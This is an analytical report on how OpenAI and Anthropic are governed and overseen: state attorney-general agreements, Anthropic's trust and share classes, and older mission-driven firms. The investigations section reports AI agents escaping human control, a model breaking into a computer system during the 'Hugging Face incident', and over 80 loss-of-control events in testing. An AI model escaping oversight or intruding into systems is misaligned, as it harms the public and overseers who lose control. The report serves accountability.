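California law makes the attorney general the main supervisor of charitable property in the state, even when the charity was incorporated elsewhere. He can act without showing a personal loss. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, step in if the Foundation's directors kept people on the Group's board who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

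Such a case would be hard to win, because courts usually defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith. The 2025 agreement helps the attorney general by adding specific duties, since it is much easier to prove that a report doesn't exist than that a director was disloyal.

Paragraph 18 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to give his office information and explanations. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and the Group's senior managers must be available every quarter. OpenAI must help set an agenda and supply "timely information about its operations". The state has to ask for the meetings, since the agreement only requires people to be "available", and the public has no right to know what is said in them.

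Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice only for changes to the Group's mission, its control or the Class N rights, and for moving either headquarters out of California. It doesn't require notice when a model escapes. Three weeks is also a short time to review such changes. Bonta's office had investigated OpenAI's restructuring plans for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Under paragraph 20, the Foundation pays for his outside experts only when they review one of these notices.

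Paragraphs 22 and 28 say that the attorney general, in agreeing not to object, relied "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and representations, and that his position depended on OpenAI having left out nothing material. This would help him in court if OpenAI had misled him, because the company couldn't easily argue that he hadn't relied on what it told him. It also shows that little of his position rested on facts he had established independently.

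Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so OpenAI can't object that a Delaware charity belongs in a Delaware court. Paragraph 27 lets the parties end the agreement only by mutual written consent, so neither OpenAI nor a future attorney general can end it alone. But a future attorney general could leave it unenforced, since no clause requires the attorney general to act on a breach.

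Jennings issued Delaware's statement of no objection herself after OpenAI had accepted her conditions, whereas California has an agreement signed by both sides. When the Delaware Department of Justice announced those conditions, it didn't name a court for disputes or a consequence for breaking them. To enforce a promise that OpenAI hasn't written into a certificate of incorporation, she would probably have to argue that the company obtained her decision under false pretences, which is harder than suing over a broken agreement.

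The Delaware attorney general's general powers make up for much of this. She can sue to protect the charity's beneficiaries without relying on her statement, and Delaware's Court of Chancery specialises in directors' duties. Some of her conditions also appear in OpenAI Group's certificate, including the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, so those conditions bind the company under ordinary corporate law.

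### If the promised report never appears

At a quarterly meeting, Bonta's staff would probably start by asking for a draft and a date. If OpenAI refused, Bonta could sue in San Francisco. He would presumably sue the Foundation, because the agreement is only between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and OpenAI's lawyer signed it for the nonprofit. The Foundation would then have to make the Group publish.

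The agreement sets no fine for a breach, and a judge would struggle to calculate damages for a missing report. The natural remedy is an order to publish the report by a certain date. If OpenAI ignored the order, the judge could hold it in contempt and fine it.

But OpenAI could satisfy such an order with a report that has little detail, because the agreement barely specifies what the report must contain. The state could threaten to reopen the restructuring on the ground that OpenAI broke the agreement. That threat isn't very credible, because a court is very unlikely to undo the restructuring of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars over a late report.

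Delaware's announcement doesn't include a public report among OpenAI's commitments, so Jennings has less to enforce on public reporting. Ordinary people can only ask an official to act. In April 2025 about 60 organisations formally petitioned Bonta, which would oblige him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The petition, which the San Francisco Foundation helped lead, asked him to sue and stop the restructuring while he dealt with the alleged abuse of charitable assets. He negotiated the October agreement instead. A private person can also sue in the state's name, but only if California's attorney general authorises it.

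### The tax authority and the stockholders

Anyone can send the IRS a complaint about a charity, but tax secrecy laws bar the IRS from telling the complainant what it did. The IRS has two main sanctions. It can revoke the charity's tax exemption, which punishes the charity for its directors' faults and leaves those directors in charge. It can also tax insiders who took more from the charity than they gave in exchange, at 25% of the excess, plus another 200% if they don't return it.

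The second sanction suits self-dealing, but it may not apply to deals made by OpenAI Group, because the Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company. A broken promise to California would usually concern the IRS only if it suggested that the charity had stopped serving its purpose.

In Delaware, stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue directors who neglect their duty to balance profit against other interests, but only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, the threshold becomes 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, which would allow thousands more investors to sue.

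It is less clear that investors would use this right to protect the mission. Most want a return and might be more likely to complain that the directors had done too much for the public. Under Delaware law, directors also owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the company's public benefit.

The Foundation is the exception, since it has a large stake and a duty to the mission. But nine of its 11 directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would have to authorise a lawsuit over their own decisions. The other two might be able to sue on the Foundation's behalf if they still count as its members under the current bylaws.

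### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Donors usually can't sue over how a charity uses their money unless they gave it on terms the law recognises. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk mainly claimed that he had done so because his early donations created a charitable trust, which lets the recipient use property only for a stated charitable purpose. He argued that OpenAI's leaders broke the trust by turning a charity for the public's benefit into a business for private gain.

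Musk also has a rival AI company, so it was in his interest to slow OpenAI down. This doesn't make his legal argument wrong, but it suggests why the law is wary of letting any interested party enforce a charity's purpose, since a competitor could invoke the mission to hurt a rival.

When the two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Paragraph 23 of the California agreement leaves everyone's rights in other litigation unchanged, and Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026.

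*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion. He lost in May because he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust. Unless an appeals court revives the case, Musk can no longer get that question decided, but the state may still be able to. California's attorney general, Bonta, generally has ten years to sue over charitable property, and he expressly reserved all his rights in paragraph 28.

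The public learned more about OpenAI's governance from the lawsuit than from any disclosure law. In discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and at trial, OpenAI and its leaders had to give answers they had not volunteered. Those answers revealed the safety committee's two formal delays, the size of Altman's outside stakes and the bylaw that made him harder to dismiss.

In November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court has accepted that an advocacy group can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter a harmful practice, so the four may qualify.

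The plaintiffs want court orders that would change the companies' conduct. But they are suing over AI agents that escaped human control, and the companies have very different structures, so even a complete victory wouldn't establish that the public can enforce a nonprofit's mission.

### The investigations of 2026

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the Group.

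The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI had answered the department's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

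OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, neither they nor the regular meetings had given him what he needed. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the allegation "pretty damning" if true, because OpenAI has publicly stressed transparency. But the allegation is one side's account. Companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena, and details of how a model broke into a computer system could help other attackers.

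Bonta based the suit on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, rather than on the charity's commitments. The complaint's title page cites those two laws but not charity law or the 2025 agreement. His choice was probably sensible, because the general laws don't require him to show what any director knew, and the unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while the agreement sets none. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled.

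The choice also suggests that the nonprofit structure added little to California's ability to respond, since Bonta could have brought much the same case against a company not controlled by a charity. He named the Foundation as a defendant, so a charity meant to restrain the business may have to pay for the business's mistakes.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The commission also plans to make executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

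The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. It could punish OpenAI for giving customers a false account of how it tests its models, but not for failing to put humanity first. Its authority is also mostly limited to for-profit businesses, so it covers OpenAI Group much more clearly than the Foundation.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases on the day of the FTC's demands. Many of their claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta. These attorneys general are acting for OpenAI's users, while Bonta and Jennings also have a duty to the charity's beneficiaries.

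### Employees who report wrongdoing

Enforcers who depend on a company for information need insiders who will talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, refused to sign even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreements.

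That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about other OpenAI agreements. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal regulators and to waive their right to rewards for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

California's SB 53 now bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The protection applies if the employees reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law's rules on frontier models. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update their officers and directors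 on them at least once a quarter.

This channel could get a warning to the board when managers had missed it or kept it to themselves. It might have helped in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when some staff had noticed suspicious activity. But a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late.

The protection is also narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It would leave out a finance manager who noticed that a director with a conflict of interest had voted on a contract. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of statutes and regulations, but a breach of the 2025 agreement isn't clearly a violation of either. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising not to retaliate against anyone who tells the two attorneys general about a breach.

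### Whether two attorneys general are enough

One reason to rely on attorneys general is that in 2025 Bonta and Jennings preserved nonprofit control of OpenAI when its own board had not. Attorneys general can also demand records without first filing a lawsuit, and unlike Musk they have no competing business. Not For Private Gain adds that the restructuring may have made their oversight more active, because they now have specific terms to check and regular meetings to check them in. But their role also shrank in one respect, because they supervise the charity, which now controls less of the business.

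Critics point out that only two state attorneys general are involved, and each has a whole state's legal work to handle. If both lose interest, nobody else can easily take over the case.

Both attorneys general are also elected, and their offices were on the ballot in November 2026. Voters can punish an attorney general who neglects OpenAI, but few people choose a candidate on that basis, and a large employer can have a lot of influence. The California agreement opens with OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first paragraph commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state. Bonta presented this as one of the concessions he had won, but it benefits California, whereas the charity is meant to benefit all of humanity. He has since sued the company, which is good evidence that its economic weight hasn't stopped him from acting against it.

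The Economic Security Project published a coalition's criticism that Bonta's 2025 deal with OpenAI failed to protect the nonprofit's mission adequately. The coalition may be right about the terms, but even a stricter agreement would have left the state relying on OpenAI to report what happened inside its laboratories. Bonta's complaint suggests that this has been the weakest part of oversight.

More private lawsuits would bring out more information, but they would also give rivals and opportunists more ways to harass a charity. California could rely less on OpenAI for information without letting everyone sue, for instance by appointing an independent monitor to work inside the company and report to the state. A cheaper step would be for Attorney General Rob Bonta to publish a yearly list of the commitments his office has checked, the evidence it used and the commitments it couldn't verify.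 He could do this without disclosing anything confidential, and employees who knew the list was wrong would have specific claims to correct.

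## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the publication of its terms

No charity controls Anthropic, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware don't have the role there that they have at OpenAI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023 and published the agreement that governs it in October 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public.

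### How the trust differs from a nonprofit parent

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group, appoints its whole board and has a committee that can halt a model's release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share of Anthropic, called Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it has no economic rights and no vote on other stockholder matters.

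The trust therefore avoids two of OpenAI's problems. It loses no money if the share price falls, and its trustees don't have duties to two organisations, because they form a separate body from the board.

The trust's powers are limited, however. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This requirement did not give the trust a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the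 trust can stop company decisions, but this seems right only if it means through the directors.

Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the board or replace some of its members, and even the board's role is vague. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit rule giving the board the final say over a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

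The trust is also a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim instead of benefiting particular people. The trustees are supposed to protect the public from decisions that favour profit, and someone needs the right to sue them if they ignore that aim. But the agreement gives this right to Anthropic itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, according to a passage that *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes from the trust's legal advisers.

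### Anthropic's case for the design

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic argued that the larger a company's effects on outsiders, which economists call externalities, the less normal corporate governance can be expected to serve the public. Stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent by negotiating terms. Members of the general public have no contract with the company, although AI might harm them or help them enormously.

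Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed Anthropic's directors to weigh the public's interests but gave the public no power over directors who didn't. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, "a different kind of stockholder" that could elect and dismiss directors without profiting from their decisions. The company had extreme events in mind and didn't expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business. It wanted its leaders to have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed first.

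The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy removes trustees' financial reason to favour profit without giving them a reason to work hard for the public. Investors who choose bad directors lose money, while trustees who do so lose, at most, some reputation. A great deal therefore depends on who the trustees are. Frazier called the choice of five people for this job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's board chose the first five, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors, much as OpenAI's first directors did.

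### Three years without the agreement

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Most changes would need the trustees' consent, but under "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without it. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because the stakes would be higher and Anthropic would have had time to fix mistakes. The announcement gave no figures for this majority. Lawyers who had helped design the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the failsafe protected stockholders' interests.

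The trust can choose directors only as long as stockholders let it keep that power, and Anthropic had not published how large a vote they would need to remove it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitored AI companies' safety commitments, saw that this gap could make the arrangement meaningless. If the threshold was low, or a few investors held enough votes to reach it, investors could remove the trust's power as soon as it did something expensive. The threat of a vote might be enough, since trustees who expected to lose would have a reason to hold back. Outsiders could not tell whether the trust was powerless, and Anthropic could have settled most of the question by publishing the threshold.

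In 2024 Stein-Perlman bought Anthropic's certificates from Delaware. They included some of the voting thresholds for changing the trust's provisions. The clearest public summary is Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page that an AI model checks against source documents. Until November 2025, holders of 75% of the relevant voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred shares, could approve a change. A majority of the founders' shares together with a majority of preferred shares, the type that venture investors usually hold, could also approve one. According to Longterm Wiki, the 75% threshold then rose to 85%.

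An 85% threshold is high, since anyone with more than 15% of the votes can block the change. But the trust agreement, which is separate from the certificate, might have contained an easier way to overrule the trustees.

Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026. In the new version, loops found no provision that let stockholders override the trust. The Class T share could become an ordinary share only if the trust consented and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders approved. Any failsafe that worked without the trustees' consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement. On 7 October that agreement was still private. So was a "Voting Agreement" mentioned in the certificate, which might have bound the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

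Anthropic published the trust agreement 19 days later, on 26 October, as one of 33 exhibits to its registration statement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and a founders' agreement as the last two exhibits. Anyone could now read the trust's rules without paying Delaware or asking Anthropic. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called the Voting Agreement, which may still be private or may have ended with the stock listing.

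### Five classes of shares

The registration statement also described who would hold power after the listing. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and investors in the public offering could buy only one.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, sharing 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
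| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' share was new, and in September The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to approve it. The share elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the Class A stockholders. The share lapses if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90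 days. If exactly three remain, two of them could control more than half of the general vote.

The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it after that.

Large investors have little formal power over Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, but their Class N shares don't vote on general matters. Stein-Perlman's fear that a few big investors might vote the trust away now looks less serious than it did in 2024. The founders' and employees' votes matter more to whether the trust survives.

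### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

The founders' share elects three directors and the trust elects four, one of whom is a "designated" director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that when the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees. The trust is therefore sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders.

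If all seven directors support releasing a model that the trustees think is too dangerous, the trustees can replace three directors with people who oppose the release. The founders' three directors stay, and so does the designated director if the committee blocks the removal and the employees agree. The board then votes four to three for the release.

The founders can't do this alone. The nominating committee has to refuse first, so its membership matters a good deal, and the employees then have to side against the trust. Their shares give them a reason to want the release, but many presumably also joined Anthropic because they worried about AI's dangers. Anthropic's staff have a vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked when they helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023. But a rule that Rijo found in the exhibits takes the voting stock away from anyone who leaves for a competitor.

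If the employees turned down the trust's candidate for an empty designated seat, the founders wouldn't automatically gain a fourth director. The board might have six members, split three to three. That could still let the founders win votes, because under the certificate in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, and the chief executive is Dario Amodei, one of the founders.

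Permanently changing the trust's powers would be harder than winning one vote on the board. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a tenth of the company between them. If they all vote the same way, they have about 55% of the general vote or more, enough to pass an ordinary resolution. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. The old certificate required 85% of the relevant votes for such a change. If a change now needed 85% of the general vote, the founders would need their special share plus about 70% of all Class A votes, including their own. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore stronger if "overrule" means defeating the trust in a particular dispute than if it means abolishing it.

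### How the trust has used its power

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect most of the board within four years. According to Longterm Wiki, the last increase in the trust's powers took effect in November 2024. But only in April 2026 did Anthropic announce that the trust's appointees had become a majority, with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

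That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The seat was still vacant in late October, when 凤凰网 published a list of the board. For five months, the trust had chosen only three of the six serving directors, and the chief executive, one of the other three, could break a tie. Anthropic redesigned its share structure during this period. The trustees could have filled the seat, though a careful search takes time and the position may have been hard to fill just before a stock listing.

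The trust has also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. With Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, that makes four, and the fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Going by these dates, the trust has not had all five trustees since 2023.

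Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee with no shares in a company may still hope for a job there. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions, but he was a trustee when the trust elected Narasimhan, who now helps oversee the managers Cuéllar works with. A rule that made trustees wait a year or two before joining the company would remove the doubt.

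The terms of office may also make trustees cautious, because a trustee who annoys colleagues could lose their seat within a year. Zinner reports that trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and that a majority of the existing trustees appoints new ones after notifying the board's nominating committee.

Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support him. Anthropic's registration statement describes them as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but the four current trustees are known for work in global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, a former trustee and alignment researcher, was the clearest exception. The directors the trust has chosen come mostly from running large companies. Such people may be very good at judging whether managers are telling them the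 truth, which OpenAI's old board found difficult, but they are less likely to notice for themselves that a safety test was badly designed.

There is no public case of the trust removing a director or forcing managers to change a decision. As with OpenAI's safety committee, outsiders can't tell whether the trust has needed to do either.

### What the listing added

In 2023 Anthropic voluntarily explained why it wanted a trust, why trustees should own no shares and why stockholders needed a way out. The rules appeared in the 2026 filings, including the check on the designated director. That check matters more to the trust's power than anything in the original announcement except the failsafe.

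Securities law set the timetable, because Anthropic couldn't sell its shares until the Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration statement effective. The Commission did so on 18 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it priced the offering. Investors can sue over a registration statement that omits important facts, and who chooses a company's board is among the most important.

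It is less certain that any rule specifically required Anthropic to file the trust agreement. The company filed it as Exhibit 99.1, and the commission's rules use 99 for additional exhibits that a company wishes to file. Anthropic's lawyers may have thought it too risky to leave out, or Anthropic may have been glad to publish it. But the company had not published it in three years as a private company, despite repeated requests. It may have wanted freedom to adjust an experiment while negotiating with investors, which is understandable, but the public was being asked to trust the arrangement then.

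The disclosure also serves investors first. According to Lichtenberg, the registration statement warns Class A stockholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Investors can decline to buy the shares, but someone worried about a dangerous model has no similar choice. The filing doesn't oblige the trustees to explain why they picked a director or left a seat empty, and the commentary they wrote for Anthropic's Public Benefit Report was voluntary.

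Anthropic's filing included the rules of a separate body that wasn't selling any shares, which is a useful precedent for OpenAI. OpenAI Group could likewise attach the mandate of the Foundation's safety committee to its own registration statement, even if no rule requires it.

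## Other mission-driven companies, and whether structure changes conduct

The structures of OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to show how well such arrangements work over decades. Mozilla, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, the chocolate company Hershey and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have longer records. At each company, people with a purpose other than enriching investors have real power over the business.

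Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, write that a nonprofit may want to control a business either to earn a steady income for charity or to make the business itself behave in a certain way. A nonprofit that wants income rarely has to choose between profit and its purpose, because profit pays for the purpose. The risk is that the money never reaches the people it is meant for. When the nonprofit wants to influence how the business behaves, the risk is that outside investors pull the business away from its mission.

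Novo Nordisk and Hershey fit the first model. Ben & Jerry's is closer to the second, although its mission board wasn't a nonprofit. OpenAI began with the second model, but Eldar and Ørberg think the 2025 restructuring moved it towards the first, because it removed the limits on investors' profits and gave the nonprofit a large stake to spend on good causes.

### Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation, a California charity, owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser, and Mozilla.ai, which the Foundation launched in 2023 with $30 million. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Mozilla has no investors. The Foundation therefore chooses its subsidiaries' directors without having to satisfy other owners. Mitchell Baker held senior positions at both the Foundation and the Corporation for years, but since February 2025 each of the three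 organizations has had its own chair.

Mozilla publishes audited accounts that cover the Foundation and its subsidiaries together, while OpenAI gave WIRED a financial statement that left out most of its business. Mozilla's accounts show that most of its revenue comes from search engines, mainly Google, that pay for a place in Firefox.

Google also makes Chrome, Firefox's main rival. In 2025, when a US court was considering remedies for Google's search monopoly, a Mozilla executive testified that losing Google's payments could put Firefox out of business. Mozilla, which campaigns for an open internet, was thus defending payments that the government considered part of the monopoly. It had kept out investors, but it still depended on its main customer, Google, whose interests could conflict with its mission. California's attorney general and the IRS can step in if the Foundation misuses charitable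 property, but they can't end Mozilla's dependence on Google.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk through a holding company but has about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry more votes than ordinary ones. Its economic stake is close to the 26% that the OpenAI Foundation received in OpenAI Group. The other stockholders can vote on Novo Nordisk's directors, but the Foundation can outvote them. Employees also elect some directors.

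Under its articles, the Foundation must provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business and research. It must also support medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter argue that the first aim requires little more than keeping control of the company, while the others require the company to stay profitable. The Foundation therefore has much the same interest in the company's profits as investors do.

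Denmark has a law for foundations that own businesses. They must register their articles, which anyone can read, and publish annual reports. The Danish Business Authority supervises them and can remove board members in some circumstances. A national governance code adds recommendations on a "comply or explain" basis, so a foundation may depart from one if it publishes its reasons.

One of these recommendations is that most members of a foundation's board should not also sit on its subsidiary's board, unless the subsidiary is a wholly owned holding company. Under the code, the OpenAI Foundation would have to explain every year why nine of its 11 directors sit on both boards. The code doesn't ban overlap, though, and a foundation could satisfy it with a weak explanation.

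In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave after failing to agree with the Foundation about the board's future. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had once run the company, became the company's chair the next month. The Foundation had used its formal control in practice, and the change it made lasted, unlike the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

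But Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and the Foundation wanted faster commercial change. Some investors disliked the Foundation's methods, but they too wanted the company to be more successful. The episode shows that a foundation with about a quarter of the shares can replace a board, but not that it could do so to make a company earn less.

### The Hershey Trust

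Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, left his fortune to a trust for a school for needy children. Fried and Reiter report that the trust has roughly 80% of the votes at the Hershey Company, enough to choose every director. A few people have usually served both the trust and the company. The trustees choose their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do, but their duty is to the school, which needs money. The company is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first. Because the company is listed, investors can read who its directors are and which of them the board considers independent.

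Pennsylvania's attorney general supervises the trust. In 2002 the trustees explored selling the company, partly because so much of the school's money depended on one stock. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, obtained a court order that temporarily blocked a sale, and the trustees then dropped the plan. Pennsylvania later changed its law so that trustees who control a company this way must notify the attorney general before giving up control.

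In a 2008 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured how investors reacted to this by comparing Hershey's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. The shares rose about 25% more than expected on news of a possible sale, and fell about 12% more than expected when the trustees cancelled it. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that the intervention cost the trust roughly $850 million and destroyed about $2.7 billion in stockholders' wealth.

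The attorney general had the power to protect the school, but on these figures he used it to favour the local economy against the school's financial interest. His decision is defensible, since share prices don't reflect the damage to a town. The case is still a warning for OpenAI, whose agreement with California starts with a promise to keep its headquarters in the state.

Later attorneys general paid more attention to the trustees. After an investigation, the trust agreed in 2016 to limit its directors' terms and pay. State supervision can therefore correct a self-appointing board, but in this case it took repeated investigations over many years.

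### Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. According to Fried and Reiter, the board had 11 seats. Nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and Unilever filled the other two seats, which were the board's only direct link to the parent company.

The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from using the trademark in ways they reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The agreement didn't make clear what would happen if a decision involved both the social mission and operations.

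For 20 years Unilever and the board of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. In 2008, by the board's account, Unilever kept a Vermont factory open after the board objected to closing it. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever had opposed the decision. US politicians criticised Unilever, and at least half a dozen states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities.

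Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period. They also report that the company published disappointing results around the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall the dispute caused.

In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories. This left him in a stronger position than before the Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end those sales. The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024, accusing it of blocking donations and political statements.

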